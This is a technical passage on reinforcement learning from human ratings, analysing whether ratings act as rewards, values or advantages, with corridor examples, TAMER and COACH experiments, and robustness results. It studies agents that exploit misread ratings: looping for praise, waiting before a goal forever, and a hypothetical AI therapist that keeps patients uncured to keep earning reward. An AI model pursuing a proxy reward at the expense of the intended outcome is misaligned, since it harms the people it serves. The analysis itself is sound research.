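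Measuring the gap to the true reward would be misleading here. In the corridor, going has an optimal advantage of 0 and a reward of 10, but $\delta$ and the loss are both zero. But small errors in some places add up over a long task. The multiplier $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 at a discount of 0.9 and 2,000 at a discount of 0.999.

The bound is too loose to be useful for optimal action values. These values are about 8.2 away from the nearest shaped version of the corridor's rewards, so the bound allows a loss of 164 in a task where the worst policy loses 9.

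### When zero is in the wrong place

Adding a constant $k$ to every rating pays the agent $k$ for each step it spends in the task. Walking and going takes two steps, so its total rises by $k + 0.9k = 1.9k$. The total for sitting forever rises by $k/(1-0.9) = 10k$. If we start from optimal advantages, sitting becomes the better choice when

$$10k - 8 > 1.9k$$

which happens once $k$ is above about 0.99. The agent then sits forever and loses 8. At that point $\delta$ is about 0.81, so the bound allows a loss of about 16, twice the actual one.

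Adding a negative constant at every step favors shorter episodes. Suppose the agent in the corridor could also quit for a reward of 0, and that quitting has an optimal advantage of −8. With a constant below about −8.9, the agent learns to quit at once instead of walking to the door. But if every episode has the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

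Constants like this can easily get into ratings. A scale from 1 to 5 has no natural zero, and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot establish one. People also praise actions that are merely correct, as the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments did.

Trainers in those experiments also created positive reward cycles. In a deterministic task without discounting, the state values cancel around a cycle, so the advantages of any policy add up to the cycle's true reward. If that reward is zero, ratings with a positive total can't be exact advantages. The praise may exceed the advantage of a step, for example, or the ratings may measure value.

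A small change to the corridor shows how praise can create a loop. Suppose the agent at the door can also step back into the corridor, for a reward of 0. The optimal advantage of stepping back is $0.9 \times 8 - 10 = -2.8$, which easily outweighs the 0 for walking to the door again. But suppose a trainer gives 1 for every correct step and −0.5 for every mistake. Walking and stepping back forever then has a total of

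$$\frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.9$$

while walking and going has a total of only 1.9. The agent shuttles back and forth, for a true return of about −5.3. The trainer could prevent this by punishing mistakes with at least 0.71. Knox and Stone's TAMER agent would go through the door with either set of ratings, because it never adds ratings up.

### What happens when the advantages are learned

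*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* tests these problems using advantages estimated from data. The researchers used gridworlds, which are small maps that an agent crosses one cell at a time. They generated artificial comparisons between clips, using the true optimal advantages as the rater's score, and fitted a number to each action in each state. A learner that assumes partial return would treat these numbers as rewards, but they are approximate advantages. One agent then took the action with the highest number in each state, and another planned with the numbers as its reward function.

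The planning agent did poorly when no clip continued past the end of the task. All the clips had three steps, so the fitting procedure could produce any constant offset, and it was largely chance whether the agent then tried to finish the task or keep going.

The fix is to include clips that continue past the end of the task. The researchers treated the end as an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where every further step has a reward of zero. Comparing a clip that finishes early with one that doesn't then shows which numbers are above zero. With such clips in the data, the planning agent improved greatly, while the agent that took the highest-rated action did about as well as before. The highest number in each state moved closer to zero, as it should for optimal advantages, but didn't quite reach it. A system based on ratings could do the equivalent by giving raters a grade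 for "the task is over and nothing is happening" and recording that grade as zero.

They also tried to force the property by subtracting each state's highest number from all the numbers in that state. In 90 small gridworlds, the two agents then performed identically. But they advise against this shift. It is unnecessary when the numbers are known to be advantages, because the agent can skip the planning and take the highest-rated action. When this isn't known, the shift might be applied to real rewards. In the corridor, that would turn −1, 0, 10 and 0 into −1, 0, 0 and −10, and the agent would sit forever.

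To explain the remaining differences between the two agents, the researchers looked at loops. If any loop has a positive total under the learned numbers, an agent that plans without discounting can collect an unlimited total by never finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, it will always finish. They predicted that planning would do at least as well as taking the highest-rated action when the resulting tendency to finish or keep looping suited the task, and no better when it did not. Across 1,080 runs, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* reports a difference in only 75, of which 73 fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

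This is good support for loops as the mechanism, although the hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small gridworlds and the runs used a set of the same size and kind. These maps were at most five cells high and two wide. The 93% of runs with no difference are weaker evidence that the mistake is usually harmless, because an agent has few ways to go wrong on such a small map. The artificial raters also had access to the exact optimal advantages, so the experiments can't show how the habits of human trainers would affect planning.

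### Why values are worse

Action values fail even when they are exact and their zero is in the right place. Since $Q^*(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + V^*(s)$, a learner that uses action values as rewards computes

$$J_{Q^*}(\pi) = J(\pi) - V^*(s_0) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, V^*(s_t)\right]$$

The first two terms are what it would compute from optimal advantages. The third is a bonus for every step the agent spends in a promising position. In the corridor, walking and staying forever has a true return of −1 but a bonus of 98, which gives $-1 - 8 + 98 = 89$. Walking and going has a bonus of only 17. The prize behind the door is counted again at each step the agent spends in front of the door, and the bonus stops accumulating once the agent takes the prize.

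If all the values are negative, the third term penalizes taking longer. Suppose an agent can finish a task in three steps with a reward of −1 each, or leave at once with a reward of −5. The three steps have optimal action values of −2.71, −1.9 and −1, whose discounted total is −5.23. A learner that treats these values as rewards will choose to leave, although the true discounted return for finishing the task is −2.71.

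A deadline reduces the loss. If the corridor task stops after ten steps and the ratings stay the same, the learner walks to the door, waits there for eight steps and goes through on the last one, because the rating for going is 10 and the rating for staying is 9. It collects the prize, but its true return is only about 2.9, which is still a loss of more than 5.

Real ratings may mix reward with value. Someone who mostly rates immediate results might still give a little credit for standing in the right place. Suppose she reports a weighted average of reward and optimal action value, with a weight of $\beta$ on the value. Her rating for staying at the door is then $9\beta$, so staying forever has a total of $90\beta$. When $\beta$ is above 1/9, this exceeds the total of 10 for going. At exactly 1/9, she rates staying at 1 and going at 10, which is the correct order by a wide margin, but any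 higher weight on value makes the agent wait forever.

### How little value it takes

Marklund and colleagues study such mixtures with rewards that belong to states. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step instead of its discounted return, so they use a *relative value* $V_*$, which is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the best possible average from each. A learned reward function $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

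$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. They call $\beta$ the *degree of conflation*. The numbers $c$ and $k$ are there because rescaling rewards or adding a constant never changes which policy has the highest average. The definition also requires that $r$ and $V_*$ don't already express the same preferences.

Their example has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave this state has a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step of reaching the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number $M$. From the terminal goal it has to return to the common state.

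With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, a full round takes 17 steps on average, with 15 in the common state and one in each of the others. The agent earns $20 - 1 = 19$ per round, so the best average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

The proofs by Marklund and colleagues contain the formulas needed to find out how much conflation produces this worst case. Setting the relative value of the common state to 0 gives:

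| State | True reward | Relative value | Learned reward with $\beta = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 1.31 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.85 |

Under the learned reward, a full round earns an average of $(1.31 + 19.85)/17$, or about 1.24 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.31 per step, so the agent stays there. By our calculation, this happens for any degree of conflation above about 0.126. The learned reward for the terminal goal is still about 15 times that for the instrumental goal, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only once every 17 steps.

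Their Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a minimum degree of 0.13, the proof requires $M$ above about 530 and $\epsilon$ below about 0.043. The example with $M = 20$ shows that this is much stricter than necessary. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, we find that a degree of about 0.002 is enough.

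Theorems 2 and 3 describe how a learner might end up with such a reward function. Suppose a person compares pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state and judges them by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes that she judges by partial return. By Theorem 2, the learned reward function is then her value function plus a constant, given unlimited data and enough overlap between the pairs to link all the states. The first state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels, so her choices depend only on the values of the states where the clips end, and the learner fits her choices by assigning rewards to those states. If her values are optimal, the degree of conflation is 1, the highest possible.

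This depends on how the learner computes a clip's partial return, which here includes a reward for the clip's last state. If it included only the reward of the state that the agent left, both clips would have the same partial return, and no reward function could explain a preference between them. For ratings, the step from value to reward is more direct, because a person who rates states by their optimal value gives the learner $V_*$ itself.

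Theorem 3 puts this learner into the three-state example. The agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 1/15$, the prize only has to exceed about 1.08, barely more than the penalty incurred in reaching it. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value that is still harmful, but they don't prove this or calculate how the degree of conflation depends on clip length.

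The mixture needn't follow their formula. Marklund and Van Roy show that the learned reward also depends on which clips people see. Suppose that in some state one action has a reward of 0 and another has 0.5, and either can lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1. If most clips show the first action ending well and the second ending badly, their bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5. The learner therefore assigns the first action the higher reward, even if the person's values are perfectly accurate. Their argument concerns comparisons, but a learner that averages ratings of the same clips and treats them as rewards would make the same mistake.

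### Whether such rewards are merely helpful shaping

Marklund and colleagues use their example to reject the defence that learned rewards containing some value merely guide the agent. According to this defence, a person gives credit for progress, the agent finds that credit sooner than it would find the prize, and it learns to do the task as the person would.

The defence is largely right for advantages. A learner that uses optimal advantages as rewards needs to look only one step ahead, because each advantage already accounts for the action's later consequences. In gridworld experiments, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* found that a standard algorithm, Q-learning, learned faster from exact or estimated advantages than from the true rewards. The comparison somewhat favoured the estimates, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm on ten sets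 of estimated advantages that they knew would lead to optimal behaviour. Choosing the highest-rated action without any further learning did better still. If the ratings are known to be optimal advantages, a learner therefore gains nothing by planning with them.

Potential shaping is safe because an agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. When a value rating is used as reward, the agent gains it on entering a state but loses nothing on leaving. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learning to steer a simulated bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to a goal and learned to ride in circles. A suitable potential would have subtracted as much reward for each retreat as it added for the next approach.

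That reward came from the designers, but something similar has happened with rewards learned from people. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human data. Marklund and colleagues describe the results for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Standing on the ladder is valuable only because it leads to the key, so this looks like a case of treating value as reward. But it is only one case, and the reward function could also have been wrong for other reasons, such as too little data about what comes after the ladder. Marklund and colleagues attribute a similar failure in another game, *Private Eye*, to a different cause. The agent kept moving around below a suspect's window, apparently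 because the learned reward function treated nearly catching him as a success.

They name two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

The corridor has both properties, because going through the door ends the task and the agent can stand in front of it indefinitely. Any task that ends on success has the first property, and many have the second, because an agent can often stop just short of finishing. But Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about severe misalignment only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also doubt that real reward functions will fit their definition of conflation exactly.

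Their hypothetical AI therapist shows what the two properties might look like outside a game. It treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. Its reward function is learned from choices between transcripts of human therapists' sessions, so it rewards short periods of abstention, which are a sensible first step. A cured patient stops coming and provides no more reward. The therapist would therefore get the most reward by repeatedly asking for another minute and never for an hour. Its provider would presumably notice and correct this behaviour, but the agent might then settle on another repeatable intermediate step that earns reward.

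## What is lost when reward ratings are followed greedily, or ratings of a changing policy are pooled

A greedy learner picks the highest-rated action in each state. It never adds ratings up, so it can't get stuck repeating a loop of actions to collect praise, but it relies on the rater to have considered future rewards. Ratings that measure only immediate reward leave those out. In the corridor, walking is rated −1 and sitting is rated 0, so the greedy learner sits forever and earns 0 instead of 8.

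### How much short-sightedness can cost

Suppose every reward in a task lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, counting the end of the task as a state where all rewards are zero. On the first step, the greedy learner earns at least as much as the best policy, because it picks the highest reward available. From then on, the best policy might earn $R_{\max}$ at every step while the greedy learner earns $R_{\min}$. Adding up the discounted differences gives

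$$\text{policy loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

This guarantee is weak because no two policies can differ in value by more than $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.9, the greedy learner is guaranteed to avoid only a tenth of that largest possible loss. In the corridor, the bound is 99 and the actual loss is 8.

A two-state example from Marklund and Van Roy comes as close to the bound as we like. The action *stay* keeps the agent in its current state, *move* takes it to the other state, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

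| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $-\epsilon$ | 0 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 |

The best policy is to stay in the good state, which gives a reward of $-\epsilon$ per step. A greedy learner moves to the bad state instead, because moving gives a reward of 0. In the bad state its two actions tie. If it breaks the tie by staying there, its return from the good state is $-0.9/(1-0.9) = -9$ at our usual discount of 0.9. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy has a return of −0.1, so the loss is 8.9, compared with a bound of 9.

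Marklund and Van Roy apply the example to comparisons. The person judges single steps by their reward, but the learner assumes she is judging by optimal advantage. No advantages fit her choices exactly, because the best action in the bad state would need an advantage of zero, so the learner finds the advantages that make her choices most likely. Marklund and Van Roy argue that the learner must then rate moving above staying in the good state, and so leaves it. By our calculation, this is right if each comparison is between two actions in the same state. If the comparisons also pair actions from different states, her preference for the good state raises the advantages of both actions there to zero, the maximum, and they tie. Ratings avoid this complication, because a greedy learner compares them directly.

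We can also calculate the loss exactly using the theorem in the previous section. With the optimal policy as the reference, a policy's loss is the discounted sum of its actions' optimal advantages, with the sign reversed. Sitting has an optimal advantage of −0.8, so an agent that sits forever loses 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of $0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$. Following reward greedily is therefore harmless when the agent's actions don't affect the next state, because the action with the highest reward then also has the highest advantage.

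### Why TAMER looks no further than the next rating

TAMER is greedy by design. Knox and Stone (2015) explain in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* how it learns a policy from a trainer's key presses. People take a moment to react, so TAMER divides each rating among the agent's recent actions. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, each step took about 0.8 seconds, and TAMER spread each rating evenly over the period from 0.4 to 0.15 seconds before the key press. If the trainer pressed a key 0.3 seconds into a step, that step received 60% of the rating and the previous step 40%. TAMER then fits its predictions to these shares by regression.

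Taking the action with the highest predicted rating amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount of zero, so the learner only has to solve an ordinary prediction problem. But the trainer has to teach the agent what to do at every step, because she can't reward it only for reaching the goal and let it work out the route.

Other researchers had also used low discount factors for human ratings. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but Knox and Stone found values between 0.7 and 0.9 in most earlier systems that learned from people. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its size.

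Knox and Stone suspected that these choices had worked because trainers give more praise than punishment. In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, 16 of 18 people did so during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those 45 did so even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris. Such praise can easily create positive cycles, which trap an agent that plans far ahead.

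### Experiments with different discounts

Knox and Stone tested this explanation in six experiments. They had published some of these experiments earlier in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, so the three publications are not independent evidence.

One experiment used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The researchers took reward models learned from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents and ran a planning algorithm on each at 15 discounts. With a discount of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, 400 steps without reaching the top. With a discount of 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents generally collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, the trainers had taught agents with a discount of zero, and might have rated an agent that looked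 ahead differently.

The next experiment addressed this by having people train the planning agent live. A simulated robot had to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers recruited online pressed one key for a rating of 1 and another for −1. Each of the 42 trainers was randomly assigned an agent with a discount of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped after five arrivals at the water or 300 steps. The agent replanned so often that it behaved almost optimally for the ratings it had received.

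Agents became less successful as the discount rose. The proportion that reached the water five times was significantly higher with a discount of 0 than with 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), but not significantly higher than with 0.7. Of the 42 learned reward functions, 35 had at least one positive cycle.

The trainers partly adapted to their agents. With a discount factor of 0, all of them gave more praise than punishment, but with 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those that did. A trainer could avoid positive cycles by only punishing, but then an agent that could end the task by failing might learn to fail quickly.

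Another solution is to make the task continue. When the agent reaches the water, it returns to the start and keeps collecting ratings, so reaching the goal no longer cuts off future praise. In the corridor, rating every action 1 above its optimal advantage made sitting forever worth 2, while walking and then going through the door was worth only 1.9. If the door returned the agent to the corridor and the ratings stayed the same, repeatedly walking and going through it would be worth 10.

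Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form and analysed data from 107 trainers. All discounts below 1 now gave similar results, and the proportion of agents that reached the water five times was highest at 0.99. They describe this as the first time a far-sighted agent had been trained with consistent success from live human ratings.

The far-sighted agents also did better in unfamiliar situations. Of the 19 agents trained successfully with a discount of 0.99, 18 found the water starting from each of the ten cells off the shortest route. When the researchers blocked the shortest route two cells before the water, 9 of the 19 still got there, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. This is the benefit of learning something like a goal instead of a list of correct actions. However, the agents might also have visited different cells during training, which could explain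 part of the difference in the starting-point test.

These successes depended on an agent that could plan over all 30 cells between moves, which is impossible in a large task. In another experiment, again with a discount of 0.99, some trainers taught an agent that planned mainly around its current position. This agent took a median of 250 steps to first find the water, while the full planner took 70. Knox and Stone suggest that mostly positive ratings made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, whose values started at zero.

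They then added a pit that was closer to the start than the water, and analysed data from 59 trainers. The full planner again did much better when the task continued than when it ended at the water or the pit. But when the task ended, the agent with the more limited planner reached the water ten times more often than the full planner, probably because it was worse at finding the loops. Knox and Stone recommend a low discount factor for current applications, and continuing tasks for research on agents that look further ahead.

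These experiments support following ratings greedily only when the trainers' ratings already take the future into account. If trainers had rated only the immediate benefit of each step, they would have given no praise until the robot reached the water, and an agent with a discount of 0 would have had nothing to guide it on the first 18 steps of the route. That agent's success suggests that trainers gave credit for progress, as Knox and Stone had assumed in 2009. Some trainers may have done so because they saw that the agent responded only to immediate ratings.

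### When ratings report advantage over the current policy

A greedy learner does better if the ratings measure advantage under the agent's current policy. Suppose it receives exact ratings for every action in every state and switches to the highest-rated action in each. The current policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so the highest advantage there is never negative. By the theorem in the previous section, the new policy improves on the old one by the discounted total of the old policy's advantages for the actions the new policy takes, so it is at least as good from every state.

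One round of ratings might not be enough to reach the best policy, though. Here is what happens if the corridor agent starts by always sitting and always staying:

| Current policy | Rating of walking | Rating of sitting | Rating of going | Rating of staying | Policy after following the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit, stay | −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Sit, go |
| Sit, go | 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Walk, go |
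| Walk, go | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −1 | Unchanged |

In the first round, walking is rated −1 because the agent would only stay at the door. The learner therefore improves its behaviour at the door but still earns 0 from the corridor. It needs a new set of ratings to learn that walking has become worthwhile.

Repeating this procedure always leads to the best policy in a finite task. If no action has a positive advantage, no change of policy can improve the return, so the current policy is optimal. Otherwise the learner switches to a policy that is strictly better in at least one state. It can never return to an earlier policy, and there are only finitely many to try, so the procedure must stop. This is *policy iteration*, with a person in place of the calculation that evaluates each policy. It requires ratings of actions that the agent doesn't currently take, so someone has to show the rater what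 those actions would look like.

### Pooling old and new ratings

Collecting new ratings after every policy change takes a lot of work, so a learner might average new ratings with old ones. TAMER's regression does something similar, although Knox and Stone suggest giving recent ratings more weight. But a table with one fixed value for walking cannot match a rater who gives it −1, then 8, then 0 as the policy changes.

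Suppose the learner has nine complete sets of ratings for the agent that sits and stays, and one set for the agent that sits and goes. The ratings average −0.1 for walking, 0 for sitting, 9 for going and −0.1 for staying. A greedy learner therefore keeps sitting and loses 8, even though the latest rating of walking was 8.

A planning learner can use the same averages safely. It calculates a total of $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8$ for walking and going, so it finds the best policy. This works because each set of advantages is the true reward function shaped by the values of the policy being rated. Averaging the sets also gives a shaped version of the true reward function, with the average of the policies' values as the potential.

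This works only if the mixture of old and new ratings is the same for every action. That is unlikely in live training, because the agent receives ratings for what it does and its habits change. Suppose the learner's ratings of walking and staying come from the first policy, while its ratings of going come from the second, when the agent already went through the door every time. Sitting is rated 0 under both policies. The pooled ratings are then:

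- walk: −1
- sit: 0
- go: 0
- stay: 0

Every rating is exact, but both the greedy learner and the planning learner will sit forever. No shaping of the true reward function can produce these numbers. Shaping leaves sitting and staying at 0 only if the corridor and the door both have a potential of 0, and going would then be 10. More ratings in the same proportions would not help. The learner needs to record which policy the agent was following at each rating, or stop using ratings once they are out of date.

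Standard results about shaping do not solve this problem. As Bahrpeyma notes, the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed, while the feedback a learner receives may shift during training.

### How COACH uses each rating

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH for ratings that change with the policy. It adjusts the policy slightly after each rating instead of storing the ratings in a table.

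The adjustment comes from the *policy-gradient theorem*, which describes how the expected return changes when the policy changes slightly. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy, and let $d^\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to a state, with later visits discounted. The theorem about advantages says that a new policy $\pi'$ improves on $\pi$ by

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

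If $\pi'$ were the same as $\pi$, the inner sum would be zero. For a very small change in $\theta$, the inner sum is therefore very small too, and we can ignore the small change in how often the agent visits each state. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. MacGlashan and colleagues start from the usual version of the theorem, which has $Q^\pi$ in place of $A^\pi$. The two versions are equivalent because the action probabilities in a state add up to 1. Raising one lowers the others by the same total amount, so subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change the gradient.

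The agent can't calculate this sum directly, because it sees only one state and action at a time. If we multiply and divide each term by $\pi(a|s)$, the inner sum becomes an average over the actions that the agent actually takes. It can then make an update after each rating $f_t$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f_t\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Dividing by the action's probability prevents common actions from having too much influence just because they receive more ratings. COACH is similar to *actor-critic* methods, except that the human trainer estimates the advantages instead of a separate component of the algorithm.

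Suppose an agent walks half the time in the corridor and always goes at the door. Walking has an advantage of about 0.73 and sitting has −0.73. If the parameter is the probability of walking, an exact rating of walking raises that probability by $0.73\alpha/0.5$, or about $1.45\alpha$. A rating of sitting raises it by the same amount, because the negative rating makes sitting less likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence result depends on several assumptions:

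- The average rating of an action equals its advantage under the current policy, apart from an amount that is the same for every action in that state. Ratings of action value under the current policy therefore also work, and so does constant praise.
- The trainer keeps track of the policy as it changes. She can't see its probabilities, so in practice she has to estimate them by watching the agent.
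- The agent chooses actions according to its current policy, and visits states with the frequencies given by $d^\pi$.

If the ratings measure reward, COACH considers only immediate reward, as a greedy learner does. In the corridor, no update would make walking more likely.

Even with correct ratings, the result guarantees only a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change can improve. For example, suppose the agent almost never walks in the corridor and, at the door, goes through only 1% of the time. The door then has a value of about 0.92, so walking has an advantage of roughly $-1 + 0.9 \times 0.92 = -0.17$. COACH makes walking even rarer, so the trainer has fewer chances to praise the agent for going through the door, and the agent may end up sitting forever. Policy iteration avoids this problem because it uses ratings of every action in every state.

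### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot that used a camera to detect a pink ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it by giving ratings of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller.

The real-time version of COACH allows for the trainer's reaction time and also applies each rating, with decreasing weight, to earlier actions. This weight halves in less than half a second for ordinary ratings but takes nearly four minutes to halve for a +4, so the trainer could use a +4 to reinforce a long sequence of actions. The convergence result does not cover this version, because a rating can affect earlier actions that had different advantages.

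COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following the ball. It failed to learn to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, because it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while the trainer was teaching it about the cylinder. It also failed when the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach.

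To explain the forgetting, the researchers built a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned a correct action. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw the ball, and trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects appeared, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it a single reward for staying still, and it moved forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large rating for staying still, so the smaller rating lowered that prediction below the one for moving forward. COACH, by contrast, makes an action more likely after any positive rating.

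This clearly demonstrates the problem with treating changing ratings as examples of a fixed function, but the rest of the comparison is weaker evidence. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative, and the trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved. The lure experiment also depended on reinforcing a long sequence of actions, which TAMER could not do, so it does not show which interpretation fits the ratings better. They chose TAMER because, to their knowledge, it was the only method of its kind that had succeeded on a similar robot, so the robot experiment does not show how COACH compares with a learner that plans ahead, such as Q-learning.

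## Whether one learner can be safe under every interpretation

A planning learner goes wrong when ratings measure value, and a greedy learner goes wrong when they measure reward. A learner that handled both would be useful when it is unclear what the raters meant. No such learner exists for ratings of single actions, although one comes close when the ratings are of longer clips.

### The formal test

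Skalse and Abate give a precise test of whether a learner can get away with the wrong interpretation. It starts from a decision about when two reward functions count as equivalent, written $R_1 \equiv R_2$. This can mean that they have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. As before, the learner assumes that tables come from $f$, while the rater follows $g$. Then $f$ is robust to the mistake if four conditions hold:

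1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$. Any reward function that the learner might infer is therefore equivalent to the true one.
2. Every table that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce.
3. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1 \equiv R_2$. The learner would succeed if its interpretation were right.
4. $f$ and $g$ differ, since otherwise there is no mistake.

They also prove a shortcut (Lemma 15). When the third condition holds and $f$ and $g$ differ, $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly if

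$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some change $t$ that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the rater has to write the table that a rater of the assumed kind would write if she had an equivalent goal.

Skalse and Abate use the test on demonstrations. Here we apply it to ratings, for rewards that depend on the state and action.

If the learner assumes that ratings are rewards, then $f(R) = R$, and the rater's table must be a reward function equivalent to the true one. Optimal advantages meet this requirement because they are a shaped version of the true reward. Optimal action values do not, which is why the corridor agent waited at the door forever.

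Suppose the learner assumes that the ratings are optimal action values. Every table of ratings is the optimal action-value function of exactly one reward function, and the best actions under that reward function are the highest-rated ones in each state. So this interpretation is safe exactly when the rater gives the top rating in each state to all of the actions that are actually best and to no others. Ratings that are optimal advantages again meet this condition. Ratings that are rewards can fail it, because the corridor rater rates sitting above walking.

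| What the ratings report | Learner assumes reward | Learner assumes optimal action value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Correct | Unsafe |
| Optimal action value | Unsafe | Correct |
| Optimal advantage | Safe | Safe |
| Advantage under one fixed policy | Safe | Unsafe |

The last row fails for the second learner because the advantages of an agent that always sits and always stays are just the rewards.

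Optimal advantage is therefore the only kind of rating in the table that both learners can use. Both still find the best policy even if the negative ratings have the wrong magnitudes.

A learner that assumes optimal advantages fails the second condition, because rewards and values can be positive. Many programs that are said to assume optimal advantages actually pick the highest-rated action, so they belong in the right-hand column.

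Skalse and Abate's Proposition 13 shows that if $f$ and $g$ can produce the same tables and one is robust to being mistaken for the other, the reverse also holds. Any table could be rewards or optimal action values, so the two entries for confusing them had to match, and both are "unsafe". Their Lemma 12 shows that data that would be inadequate under the right interpretation are also inadequate under a mistaken one. Optimal state values are therefore unsafe under any interpretation, because they may not determine the best action when rewards depend on actions.

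A graded version of the test requires only that the inferred reward function lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. Skalse and Abate show that, in this version, $f$ can pass with $g$ while $g$ fails with $f$, even when both can produce the same tables. But if $f$ passes with $g$, any two reward functions that share a table under $g$ are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, because both are within $\epsilon$ of the reward function the learner infers from that table.

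### Why single-action ratings allow no safe learner

A cleverer learner might not commit to a single interpretation, but it still can't have zero loss under both reward and optimal action value. The earlier table fits both, with ratings of −1 for walking, 0 for sitting, 10 for going and 0 for staying. If these are rewards, sitting forever loses 8. If they are optimal action values, the true rewards for walking and staying are −10 and −9, so the agent should sit, and walking to the door and going through it loses 1. Any learner receives the same four numbers in both cases and has to respond in the same way, so it loses something in at least one.

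The learner can limit its expected loss by choosing at random. Suppose it makes one random choice at the start, walking with probability 8/9 and sitting forever with probability 1/9. Its expected loss is $8 \times 1/9 = 8/9$ if the ratings are rewards, and $1 \times 8/9 = 8/9$ if they are action values.

No learner can guarantee less. Let $x$ be the average of $0.9^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps before the agent first walks (and $0.9^T$ counts as 0 if it never does). Going through the door at once is best under both readings, so the losses are at least $8(1-x)$ under the first and $x$ under the second. Weighting them by 1/9 and 8/9 gives

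$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot 8(1-x) + \tfrac{8}{9}\cdot x = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

whatever $x$ is, and the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average. An agent that draws afresh at every step can reach the same guarantee, but it should then walk with probability 4/9, because it gets many chances.

This bound applies only to the example. If we multiply all the ratings by 100, the unavoidable loss is about 89, so the loss from hedging has no general upper limit. The calculation also treats a unit of loss as equally bad under both interpretations.

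### What a prior over interpretations adds

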